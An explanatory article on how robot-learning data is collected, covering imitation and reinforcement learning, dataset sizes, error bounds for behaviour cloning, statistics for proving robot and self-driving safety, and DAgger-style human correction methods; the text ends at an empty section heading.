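# Collecting data for robot learning under safety constraints and human oversight

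## How robots learn and where their data comes from

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a machine acquires its behaviour from data. Older industrial robots follow motions that an engineer has programmed. This has worked in factories since the early 1960s because a factory can arrange for every part to arrive in the same place. In a kitchen or a hospital ward, objects are not always in the same place, so developers use learning to handle the variation. Learning needs records of robots, or of something close to a robot, acting on real objects, and these records are scarce. Some of the most useful ones come from robots that already work among people, where a badly trained robot can break things or hurt somebody.

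Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table after a meal by dropping the bottles in a bin, loading the plates into a rack and setting the cups upright. A learned function, called the policy, controls the arm. It repeatedly takes in what the robot senses and returns the next action, until the table is clear or something goes wrong. One such attempt from start to finish is called a rollout, or episode.

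In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies for nearly this job on a station with two arms. The policies receive three images of 224 by 224 pixels, one from a camera above the table and one from a camera on each gripper, plus 14 numbers for the arms' position. They output the next 30 target positions for the joints. The station carries out 30 of these a second, so one output covers about a second of movement.

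### Imitation, and trial and error

Training usually begins with a person controlling the robot to clear the table. This direct control, whether on site or remote, is called teleoperation. The person might, for instance, move a small replica of the arm while the real arm copies its movements. Each recording is called a demonstration, and imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations.

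Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains step by step. The model gets the camera images and the robot's state at one moment of a recording and predicts the next action. The training program compares the prediction with what the person actually did, then adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference. In symbols, if *o* is what the robot sensed at some moment, *a* the action the person took, and π_θ the policy with parameters θ, training looks for the θ that makes the average of

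L(π_θ(*o*), *a*)

as small as possible over all recorded moments, where L measures how far apart two actions are.

That expression does not include whether the table ends up clear. A policy can match the person closely at every recorded moment and still drop a plate, because a small error carries the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, where the next error is larger. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets. Hoque (2024), in the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets*, puts it first among the obstacles to applying the language-model recipe to robotics.

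Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the outcome. The arm tries the task and receives a reward (say, one point for every item in the right place), and training changes the policy to increase the expected total reward. An arm that starts by moving at random may never rack a single plate, so it never earns a point and there is nothing to reinforce. The newsletter Understanding AI recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot learned nothing when it was rewarded only for finishing the job. It needed 50 hours of training with extra rewards for intermediate steps, and about six hours with 25 human demonstrations. Trial and error works much better when the policy already succeeds some of the time, and imitation is one of the best ways to get it there.

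Many current systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the plates in the rack") and output robot actions. Developers typically start from a model already trained on images and text, attach a module that produces actions, and continue training on robot data. Allshire and colleagues built theirs on Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and added an action module with only 42 million. After training on 7,000 hours of internal data, their best VLA completed the bottle task in 67.3% of trials, the dish rack task in 30%, and the mug task, which involves turning mugs right side up, in 1%. When they changed only the connection between the language model and the action module, success on the bottle task fell as low as zero with the same data, so performance evidently depends on more than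 the amount of data.

Other developers report much higher success rates on tasks they chose themselves. The startup Generalist's *GEN-1* (April 2026) reports that the company's model reached 99% on several tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones, with about one hour of robot data for each. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports that the model's successor can attempt a new task after a single example lasting 3 to 12 seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short, simple tasks, and 83% after brief further training on five minutes of data per task. Teaching a robot one more simple task now takes little additional data, provided the model has already been trained on an enormous amount.

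A newer family, the world action model, also learns to predict how the scene will change as the robot acts. One example is NVIDIA's GR00T 2, introduced in November in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). NVIDIA reports in *What Is a World Action Model?* that GR00T 2 succeeds at new tasks in new places more than twice as often as leading VLAs.

### What a robot record contains

A recording of the arm at the table consists of several synchronised data streams. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's data, lists three basic components: the sensor observations, the robot's state, and the command it received. The state is usually the angle of every joint, or the position and orientation of the wrist, together with the opening of the gripper. Some datasets add force and torque, which capture the overall load on the wrist or joints. Others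 add readings from touch sensors in the fingers, which show where the contact is and whether a glass has begun to slip. A few include sound.

ABC-130K, the dataset that Allshire and colleagues released, holds 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks. The episodes average about 95 seconds. The dataset's page, *ABC-130k*, describes the robot as a station with two arms of six joints each. Annotators have also marked where each subtask starts and ends in 1,552 hours of the data.

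Text from the web contains none of these streams. It is also far easier to turn into training data, since a developer can hide the next word of any sentence and train the model to predict it. Potter cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text (a token is a word or part of one). No comparable public stock of data exists for robots.

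A video of a waiter clearing a table shows which objects matter, what order to take them in and roughly how to hold them. But O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that video doesn't capture joint torques, the sense of touch or the limits of a particular robot's motors. For example, two grips on a wine glass can look identical on film even if one is tight enough to break it.

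### Where the records come from

Ye and colleagues arrange data sources as a pyramid. Data from physical robots is at the top, because the same robot can execute the recorded actions directly, and general web data is at the base. Data lower in the pyramid is cheaper to scale up but less like actions a robot can execute.

Teleoperation is the most direct source of training data and among the most expensive. Every hour requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Operators often cannot feel what the gripper touches, which makes them slow and clumsy, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings is usable. Teleoperation can also damage the robot or the objects it handles, and injure anyone within reach of the arm. Potter mentions accidents in which an operator forgot they were connected to the robot and made a sudden movement it could not handle.

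Robots can learn from corrections made while they work under their own policy. When a robot hesitates over a stack of plates or reaches for the wrong thing, a person takes over, corrects it or stops it, and the system records the intervention as training data. Hoque argues that such arrangements are the key to the recent growth of large robot deployments in driving and warehouse work, because a robot with human help can start work before it is reliable alone. This requires a supervisor's attention. It also puts more people at risk than laboratory work does, because customers, co-workers and passers-by are near a robot that still makes mistakes and needs supervision.

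In autonomous rollouts, the arm practises by itself and records everything, including failures. QT-Opt, a 2018 grasping project, gathered 580,000 attempts this way in about 800 hours. Each attempt takes little human labour but still wears the hardware. In The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Jim Fan, a director of AI at NVIDIA, names time, wear, safety and resets as the limits on real-world robot learning. Ye and colleagues add that the data reflects what the current policy does, so a poor policy can produce many poor attempts. Because nobody is at the controls, the safety of the robot and its surroundings depends on the limits engineers have built in.

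In simulation, a robot practices in a computed scene instead of at a physical table. Building the scenes takes skilled work, but each additional attempt then takes almost no effort. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that 11 hours of computing produced synthetic trajectories equal to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Nobody can get hurt while the simulation runs. The risk of injury begins with the first run on a physical arm, where friction and contact differ from the simulation and performance may drop.

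Recordings of people require no robot. Workers do ordinary tasks while wearing cameras, gloves or exoskeletons, or while holding a gripper that logs its own movement. The cost is mostly wages and devices. The main risk is to privacy, including that of people who never agreed to take part. Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 a startup named Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free; its cleaners wore cameras under the brims of their caps, and the company planned to sell the recordings to robotics firms. Reka, an AI company, pays people to film their own household routines. For the dataset in Humaid Tech's *EgoViz-120* (2026), the camera wearers agreed to recording and publication, while software blurs faces to protect anyone in the background.

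### How much data there is

Published totals range from under a hundred hours of data to a million. ABC-130K was the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks in September 2026, and it has the most hours of any robot dataset in the November survey by Ye and colleagues. HIW-500 has over 500 hours from 12 homes.

The proprietary totals are much larger. Xiaomi (2026) gives separate figures for data from handheld grippers and from robots it ran in real homes. Zhang's *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026) reports the output of a Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots. *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, covers Riemann Dynamics, which aims to collect a million hours of data by the end of 2026. Boden AI released a much smaller set of RL attempts and human interventions on physical robots in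 September, according to Gasgoo's *Boden AI Open-Sources 82.23 Hours...* (2026).

| Collection | What it records | Hours | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Human-1M | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000, of which 100,000 released | Company figure, reported by O’Shei |
| Generalist, data for GEN-1 | People wearing low-cost devices | Over 500,000 | Company figure |
| Riemann Dynamics, data for Riemann-1.0 | Robot training data | 232,000 | Company figure, reported by 量子位 |
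| Xiaomi, pretraining | People using handheld grippers | 100,000 | Company figure |
| Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics | Robots in a training centre | Nearly 30,000 | Centre's figure, reported by Zhang |
| RekaDaily-10k | People filming their own homes | 10,865 | Open dataset |
| Xiaomi, later training | Robots in real homes | Over 7,200 | Company figure |
| ABC-130K | Teleoperated two-arm robots | 3,553 | Open dataset |
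| Boden AI | Robots under RL, with interventions | 82.23 | Open dataset |

Most of the very large totals consist of people's movements. The totals that clearly come from robots stop in the tens of thousands of hours, so an hour in the first row is not equivalent to an hour of ABC-130K. Generalist trains its base model without any robot data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reported 270,000 hours of data, and five months later the total was over half a million. NVIDIA also moved toward human data, pretraining its GR00T N1.7 model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video, whereas the previous version relied on a few thousand hours of teleoperation.

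Nobody seems to agree on how to count the data. 量子位 cites an estimate by the Chinese research firm 亿欧智库 that the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data on physical interaction, but Generalist's collection alone would account for all of it. Presumably the estimate applies a stricter standard of quality or misses private collections. Data on human corrections is scarce however it is counted. Boden AI's release, which captures what happens when a policy goes wrong and a person steps in, is about a fortieth the size of ABC-130K.

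Robots need large datasets from deployment at scale, but they are not yet reliable enough to be deployed at that scale. Hoque's thesis calls this both a "chicken-and-egg problem" and a "catch-22". Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of the robotics startup Skild, described the problem in the same terms to Understanding AI in 2026. Robots have to do some useful work before their deployments can yield good data, and reaching that point already takes a lot of data.

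## Why safe deployment and data depend on each other

Hoque's catch-22 is about dataset size, but a bigger dataset would not remove it. A robot can collect some of the data it needs only in situations it reaches by making mistakes. It also needs data on accidents, which nobody wants to cause on purpose. Even a robot that has learned its job perfectly must work near people for a long time before anyone can show that it is safe around them. Solving one of these problems often does little to solve the others.

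### States that nobody demonstrated

Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action in one step out of a thousand on recordings held back from training. Over an attempt of 200 steps, that suggests 0.2 mistakes, or one mistake in every five attempts. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed why the true figure can be far worse. The error rate was measured only in situations that the human expert got into, so it doesn't predict how often the policy will err once distribution shift has carried the arm into other situations.

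Their result puts a ceiling on the damage. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation taken from the expert's own runs. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running the policy π for T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, the extra cost can reach 0.001 × 200² = 40. If each wrong step has a cost of 1, that is up to 40 wrong steps, compared with 0.2 under the simple estimate. T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and each one can lead to up to T wrong steps. Doubling the task to 400 steps raises the maximum to 160.

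Many policies will do better than the ceiling. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow with the square of T. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time from its own earlier outputs. With the same ε and T, the formula for that example gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps, which is less than half the ceiling but almost 90 times the simple estimate.

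The bound stops being informative for long tasks, because the total loss over T steps can never exceed T. At an error rate of 0.001, this happens after 1,000 steps, which is about a third of the way through an average ABC-130K episode for a robot acting 30 times a second. Policies that choose a second of movement at once make far fewer decisions, but each decision is harder to get right.

How much a mistake adds to the total cost depends largely on whether the robot can undo it. Ross and colleagues give a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An arm that grips a cup off-centre can let go and try again, so u is small. With u = 5, the extra cost in the earlier example is at most 1. If the arm drops and smashes a plate, it can't undo the mistake, and u can be as large as T, which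 brings back the original bound. The mistakes that matter most for safety tend to be irreversible.

The second bound is also conditional, because its ε must hold in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Ross and colleagues note that when the physics is unknown and complex, nobody can calculate those situations. A developer can only sample them by running the policy. Their algorithm, DAgger, does this and asks an expert for the right action in each situation that comes up. They tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no physical damage. On a physical robot, the same procedure means running a policy known to be imperfect.

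### Examples of danger

Running an imperfect policy produces plenty of ordinary mistakes, but dangerous situations are rarer, and developers have good reasons to avoid them. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) observe that most collection efforts gather and release only expert recordings with successful outcomes. A policy trained on these may never have seen a pan catch fire or a child reach for a knife the robot is holding. They argue that teaching robots to behave safely in dangerous situations may require developers to put people and robots in harm's way during data collection, and they call the safety implications "largely underexplored". They identify a risk that published totals of robot data leave out, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure how much danger collection involves in practice.

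Waiting for dangerous events to occur during trial and error is a poor way to collect data on them. Sinha and colleagues describe physical rollouts as expensive and dangerous, yet these rollouts contain few of the rare events that may matter most.

How much danger the data must contain depends on the hazard. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states, such as a collision, a fall or excessive force on a person. Semantic safety covers common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, leave a blanket on a space heater or hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. Handing over the blueberry is dangerous even if the robot's arm moves gently. Sinha and colleagues see a spectrum between the two kinds of safety,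 with semantic hazards depending more on context and their harm tending to follow later.

Robots can learn much about semantic hazards from text. A robot does not have to mix bleach with ammonia to learn that the mixture is dangerous, because VLAs start from models trained on text that repeats this warning many times. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest text, images and human videos from the web as a partial workaround, though they consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint. A robot that has the right rule may still not follow it, since its model can produce a sensible plan while the arm's movements contradict it.

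Engineers can specify many limits on physical hazards without accident data. For example, "Do not press on this cable with more than 5 newtons" is precise, and control theory has decades of methods for enforcing such limits. Contact makes enforcement much harder. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, explain that the equations governing a tool change abruptly when it goes from moving freely to hitting a surface, sticking to it or sliding along it. A safety guarantee that holds in one phase may fail in the next. A robot that tries to reach a position even slightly inside a stiff surface also exerts a large force. Data from failures and near misses would help, but Zhang and colleagues report that good contact data of this kind is scarce, which they give as one reason safety lags in VLAs. Text is of little use here because written warnings don't include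 force readings, such as those from a glass about to crack.

Dangerous data therefore seems most necessary for hazards that consist of forces. Developers can stage some of these cheaply, with plastic cups or a dummy hand and nobody else in the room. It is harder to stage what people do around a robot, such as flinching, grabbing the arm or letting a toddler wander in. A world model could generate such scenes without risk to anyone. However, Sinha and colleagues point out that these models are poor at predicting situations absent from their training data, so a shortage of recorded accidents also limits how well they can simulate new ones.

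### Proving that a robot is safe

Even if a robot already behaves well, someone still has to show that it does. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, which it credits to Hanley, to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero. The rule works for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can claim only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below about 3%.

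The same calculation applies to hours of operation if the rate of harm stays constant. To show that a robot causes fewer than one harmful event per 100,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 hours with no such event. A hundred robots working 8 hours a day accumulate 800 hours a day, so the test takes 375 days. The 300,000 hours are 84 times as many as ABC-130K contains, and all of them must come from the policy under test. If one harmful event occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours, or 593 days.

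A robot also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A robot right at the limit, causing an average of one harmful event per 100,000 hours, has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 hours without one. Even a robot ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. The test also puts people nearby at risk, since a robot at the limit would be expected to cause three harmful events over the full 300,000 hours. Sinha and colleagues call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition" and conclude that developers must rely heavily on offline evaluation.

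Self-driving cars have faced this problem for longer than most robots. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. For a record without failures they used

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where n is the number of miles, C the confidence level and R the probability of completing a mile without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Matching that rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, which is the 3/n rule again. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet, with 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then.

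The distance depends heavily on the type of harm and on what the developer wants to show. The times in the table are for the same 100 cars.

| Type of harm | To show a rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | To measure the car's own rate to within 20%, if it is near the human rate | To show a rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
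|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. In a RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in only six weeks, but developers would have to put 10,000 driverless cars on public roads before the test could justify doing so.

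Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It still does not report deaths as a separate category, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Evidence about milder, more common harms can arrive years earlier, and the evidence on injuries is already much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a similar difference, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

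The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but a robot's failure rate can change as it learns. Strictly, every retraining resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, because a small change to a policy can have a large effect, as it did when Allshire and colleagues altered one connection in their VLA. Waymo nevertheless pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would reduce statistical power, and it evaluates each new release separately before deployment.

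Older evidence can still inform a safety assessment. One way to use it is conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a few modest beliefs about the system, adopts the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them, and then updates on the operating record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to autonomous vehicles and finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims, although confidence in very low failure rates may still require an infeasible amount of failure-free operation.

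*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a new context, where the probability of adverse scenarios is 9% instead of 14%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new context, confidence in the safety claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old context raises it to about 0.899, and more old evidence after that adds very little. The example relies on adverse scenarios being less likely in the new context.

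*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar research on changes to the vehicle itself, which applies evidence from before a change to the changed vehicle by assuming that the change was an improvement. A developer who retrains a robot policy is often still trying to find out whether the new policy is an improvement.

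### How strict the circle is

The 300,000-hour figure comes from a strict limit, and many mistakes don't require one that strict. If a restaurant can accept one broken cup per 1,000 hours, the developer needs 3,000 hours without a breakage, and 100 robots can complete those in under four days. Sinha and colleagues recommend safety metrics that separate failures by severity. A robot that folds towels could reasonably start work with far less evidence of safety than one that lifts patients out of bed.

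Engineers can also reduce the harm a robot can do without improving its policy. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy in a collision to a quarter. Zhang and colleagues describe controllers that slow down before contact, limit force over time, or draw on an "energy tank" that caps how much energy the robot can put into its surroundings. Soft materials make collisions less harmful, and a fence keeps people out of reach.

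Evidence about such limits remains valid when the developer retrains the policy, because a fence or a weak motor stays the same. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) makes a related argument when it recommends pairing a car's learned system with a safety subsystem that does not depend on machine learning, is sufficient to avoid accidents, and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Assessors can then start with more confidence than they could have in the learned system, and need less evidence from road testing. The paper presents this as a partial solution that is good enough when the requirements are not extreme. Safety filters apply a similar idea to a robot's individual actions.

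Safety restrictions also limit the data a robot can collect. A robot behind a fence records nothing about people, and a slow arm records only slow movements. When the developer removes the fence or raises the speed, the policy meets unfamiliar situations just when it can do more harm. These restrictions also do little about semantic hazards, because a slow, weak arm can still serve peanuts to someone who is allergic to them.

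A developer can try to manage this by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. Before each stage, the assessor calculates a conservative lower bound on the probability that the vehicles will operate without failure for a limited future period. Early evidence supports only a cautious deployment, which limits the risk. If the period passes without a failure, the bound rises and the deployment can grow.

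By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a harmful event support a limit of roughly one per 1,000 hours, and 30,000 hours support one per 10,000. Unsafe robots also tend to cause a harmful event early. If a robot's true rate is one harmful event per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit in the earlier example, a fleet of 100 will have its first event after 12.5 days on average. Somebody may still get hurt in that time, so the confidence needed to begin the first stage has to come from sources other than deployment, such as offline tests or limits built into the hardware.

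In a commentary for RAND, Kalra suggested that allowing self-driving cars onto the road while they were still somewhat worse than human drivers might save more lives overall, if developers used the early deployment to improve them faster. She also warned that public anger after a crash could stop the whole industry. The argument for early deployment applies poorly to most household robots. Human drivers in the United States were killing about 30,000 people a year, so better cars could prevent a great deal of harm, whereas clearing a table by hand hurts very few people. Releasing an unproven table-clearing robot would have to be justified by convenience or saved labour, which justify less risk.

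Developers often deploy early by keeping a person ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock reported that companies almost always tested their self-driving cars with trained operators behind the wheel. Hoque proposes a similar arrangement for robots, in which the robot does a growing share of the work as it improves. Supervision makes the safety record harder to interpret, because a month without accidents reflects the work of both the robot and the supervisor. After each takeover, the developer has to work out what the robot would have done if left alone. But the takeover also yields a recording of a competent person acting in a situation that the robot's policy led to, and ordinary demonstrations contain very few such situations.

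## Human demonstrations, corrections and preferences

Researchers have been refining ways to collect human corrections of a robot's mistakes since 2010. Most of their methods are based on DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues. These methods differ mainly in who controls the robot when something goes wrong, which largely determines how risky it is to collect the data.

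### DAgger

DAgger starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Have an expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
3. Add the labelled situations to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy performs best in validation.

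Suppose the table-clearing arm grips a cup off-centre and starts to tip it. The expert's label for that moment might be "lower the cup and let go". In the simplest version of DAgger, the label does not change what the arm does, so the arm keeps tipping the cup and the expert labels the next moment too. The training data for the next policy then includes examples of what to do with a tipping cup.

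In the racing game that Ross and colleagues used, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Training on more of the expert's own laps did not make the policy fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so no demonstration covered what to do right next to an obstacle.

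Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger can replace the quadratic growth of errors with roughly linear growth. If the number of rounds N is at least about proportional to uT, one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

T is still the number of steps, and u is still the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. ε_N is the average error of the best single policy, picked in hindsight, over the situations from all N rounds. O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. Doubling the task length therefore doubles the main term, but quadruples the extra cost in the quadratic bound.

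The proof requires a training method whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy. Ross and colleagues get this property by using strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions, but the losses of large neural networks don't have this shape. They also assume unlimited attempts in each round. With only a few, the number of rounds required for their guarantee grows with the square of T. The term ε_N is small only if some policy of the chosen type can match the expert in all the collected situations, which may be impossible if the expert sees things the robot's cameras don't capture. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the bounds don't guarantee performance with finite data.

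The guarantee also covers only the finished policy, and earlier policies can do damage while they collect the data. Ross and colleagues allow the expert to control a share β of the steps, which falls from round to round. They found that setting β to zero after the first round often worked best. On a physical robot, that would mean running the least trained policy without the expert's help.

### Who takes control

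People find it hard to label actions when somebody or something else is driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues explain in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that people rely on feedback from the machine they control. They get no feedback if the machine never carries out their actions. If control switches at random, the machine seems to lag, and people may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when trying to steady an aircraft.

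In HG-DAgger ("HG" stands for "human-gated"), the policy runs until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers the system back to safety without interruption, and returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during the takeover go into the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars while a safety driver sat ready. The behaviour-cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that they had too little data from the car for strong statistical conclusions, and state in a footnote that their method is unsuitable where the person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

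The moments when people take over control are also useful data. Kelly and colleagues trained several neural networks on the same task and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They logged the uncertainty at every takeover and set a threshold from the later entries. In simulation, the policy had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre when it started in situations below the threshold as when it started above it.

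Human gating requires somebody to watch the robot the whole time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, had the robot request help instead, under two conditions. The first is novelty, which they measure, much like Kelly and colleagues, as the disagreement among several policies. The second is risk,

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will complete the task after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later success counting for less. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still demand great precision. A feeding robot may have brought a spoon close to somebody's mouth many times, but it has little room for error when it does so again.

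The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of steps, and the method sets each threshold so that only the top 1% of past values exceed it. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median. These conditions are stricter than the ones for requesting help, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

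Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated task in which an arm threads a ring onto a peg. After training, the policy succeeded without human help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. Removing either the novelty or the risk condition reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. Part of its advantage over HG-DAgger may come from extra data, because people supplied about 44 actions per successful training episode under ThriftyDAgger and 20 under HG-DAgger. On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human input and their results were closer. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10 and behaviour cloning in none.

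In another experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, the participants played a memory card game between the robots' requests for help, while with HG-DAgger they spent the whole session watching the robots. Fleet-DAgger later extended this kind of supervision to larger groups of robots.

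Robot gating makes safety depend less on the supervisor's attention and more on the robot's own estimates. Several networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, in which case the robot doesn't request help. In the ring task, the policy trained with LazyDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method, succeeded in only 11 of 20 trials even with a person on call, while ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20. When a robot fails to request help, dropping a ring does little harm, but many household mistakes do more.

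### Making corrections count

Takeovers usually fill a small part of the recorded time, so ordinary training gives them little influence. A developer can multiply the loss at each recorded moment *i* by a weight w_i and minimise

Σ w_i L(π_θ(o_i), a_i)

Intervention Weighted Regression, a method from 2020, gives corrections more weight, according to Ye and colleagues. For example, if corrections make up 5% of the moments in the data, a weight of 19 on each gives them as much influence as all the other moments combined.

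*Sirius* (2023) gathers interventions while the robot is deployed and keeps adding them to the training data. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses interventions to estimate the person's trust in the robot and weights the samples accordingly. A person who takes over has presumably stopped trusting the robot, so the robot's last few actions before the takeover are poor examples to imitate. Its actions during a long stretch without interruption are probably fine to imitate.

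By 2026, developers were applying these ideas to VLAs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, trained a two-armed household robot on equal numbers of corrected and demonstrated trajectories. They also directed correction work to the parts of a job where the robot was weakest. If N is the number of sub-tasks and s_i the current success rate on sub-task *i*, its share of the corrections is

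w_i = 0.05 + (1 − 0.05N) × (1.05 − s_i) / Σ_j (1.05 − s_j)

If two sub-tasks succeed 90% and 40% of the time, the weaker one gets 78% of the corrections. Reserving a fixed 5% for each sub-task helps keep the robot from forgetting what it already does well.

Developers still differ on whether to keep the parts of an attempt that the policy controlled. *DeMaVLA* (2026), on a model for folding several kinds of clothing, follows HG-DAgger and records only the person's corrections. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compares both options on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. The initial policy, trained on human demonstrations, completed an average of 6.82% of the task. After two rounds of corrections, this rose to 79.77% with training on complete corrected attempts and to 69.77% with training on the interventions alone. The policy's actions between takeovers therefore seem worth keeping, at least when a person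 has made sure that the attempt ends well.

A robot's need for human help can fall quickly during training. In *Recova* (2026), DAgger-style training raised a policy's mean success from 23.8% to 77.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are far too few to show that the robot no longer needs a supervisor, because a robot that needed help in a third of episodes would still go seven without it about 6% of the time.

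In simulation, people can collect corrections without running a poor policy on hardware. For *ClothDojo* (2026), a person reviewed 800 simulated attempts at flattening clothes and 800 at folding them, and picked ones that had gone wrong. The person then restored the simulation to a point before or during each failure and finished the job in virtual reality. The winner of the online round of a 2026 folding contest built a similar tool but found it of limited use. *Learning to Fold* (2026) explains that controlling a robot through the simulator was so hard that the policy soon folded better than its human teacher. The version of the tool for a physical robot became one of the most useful in the project.

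### When more demonstrations stop helping

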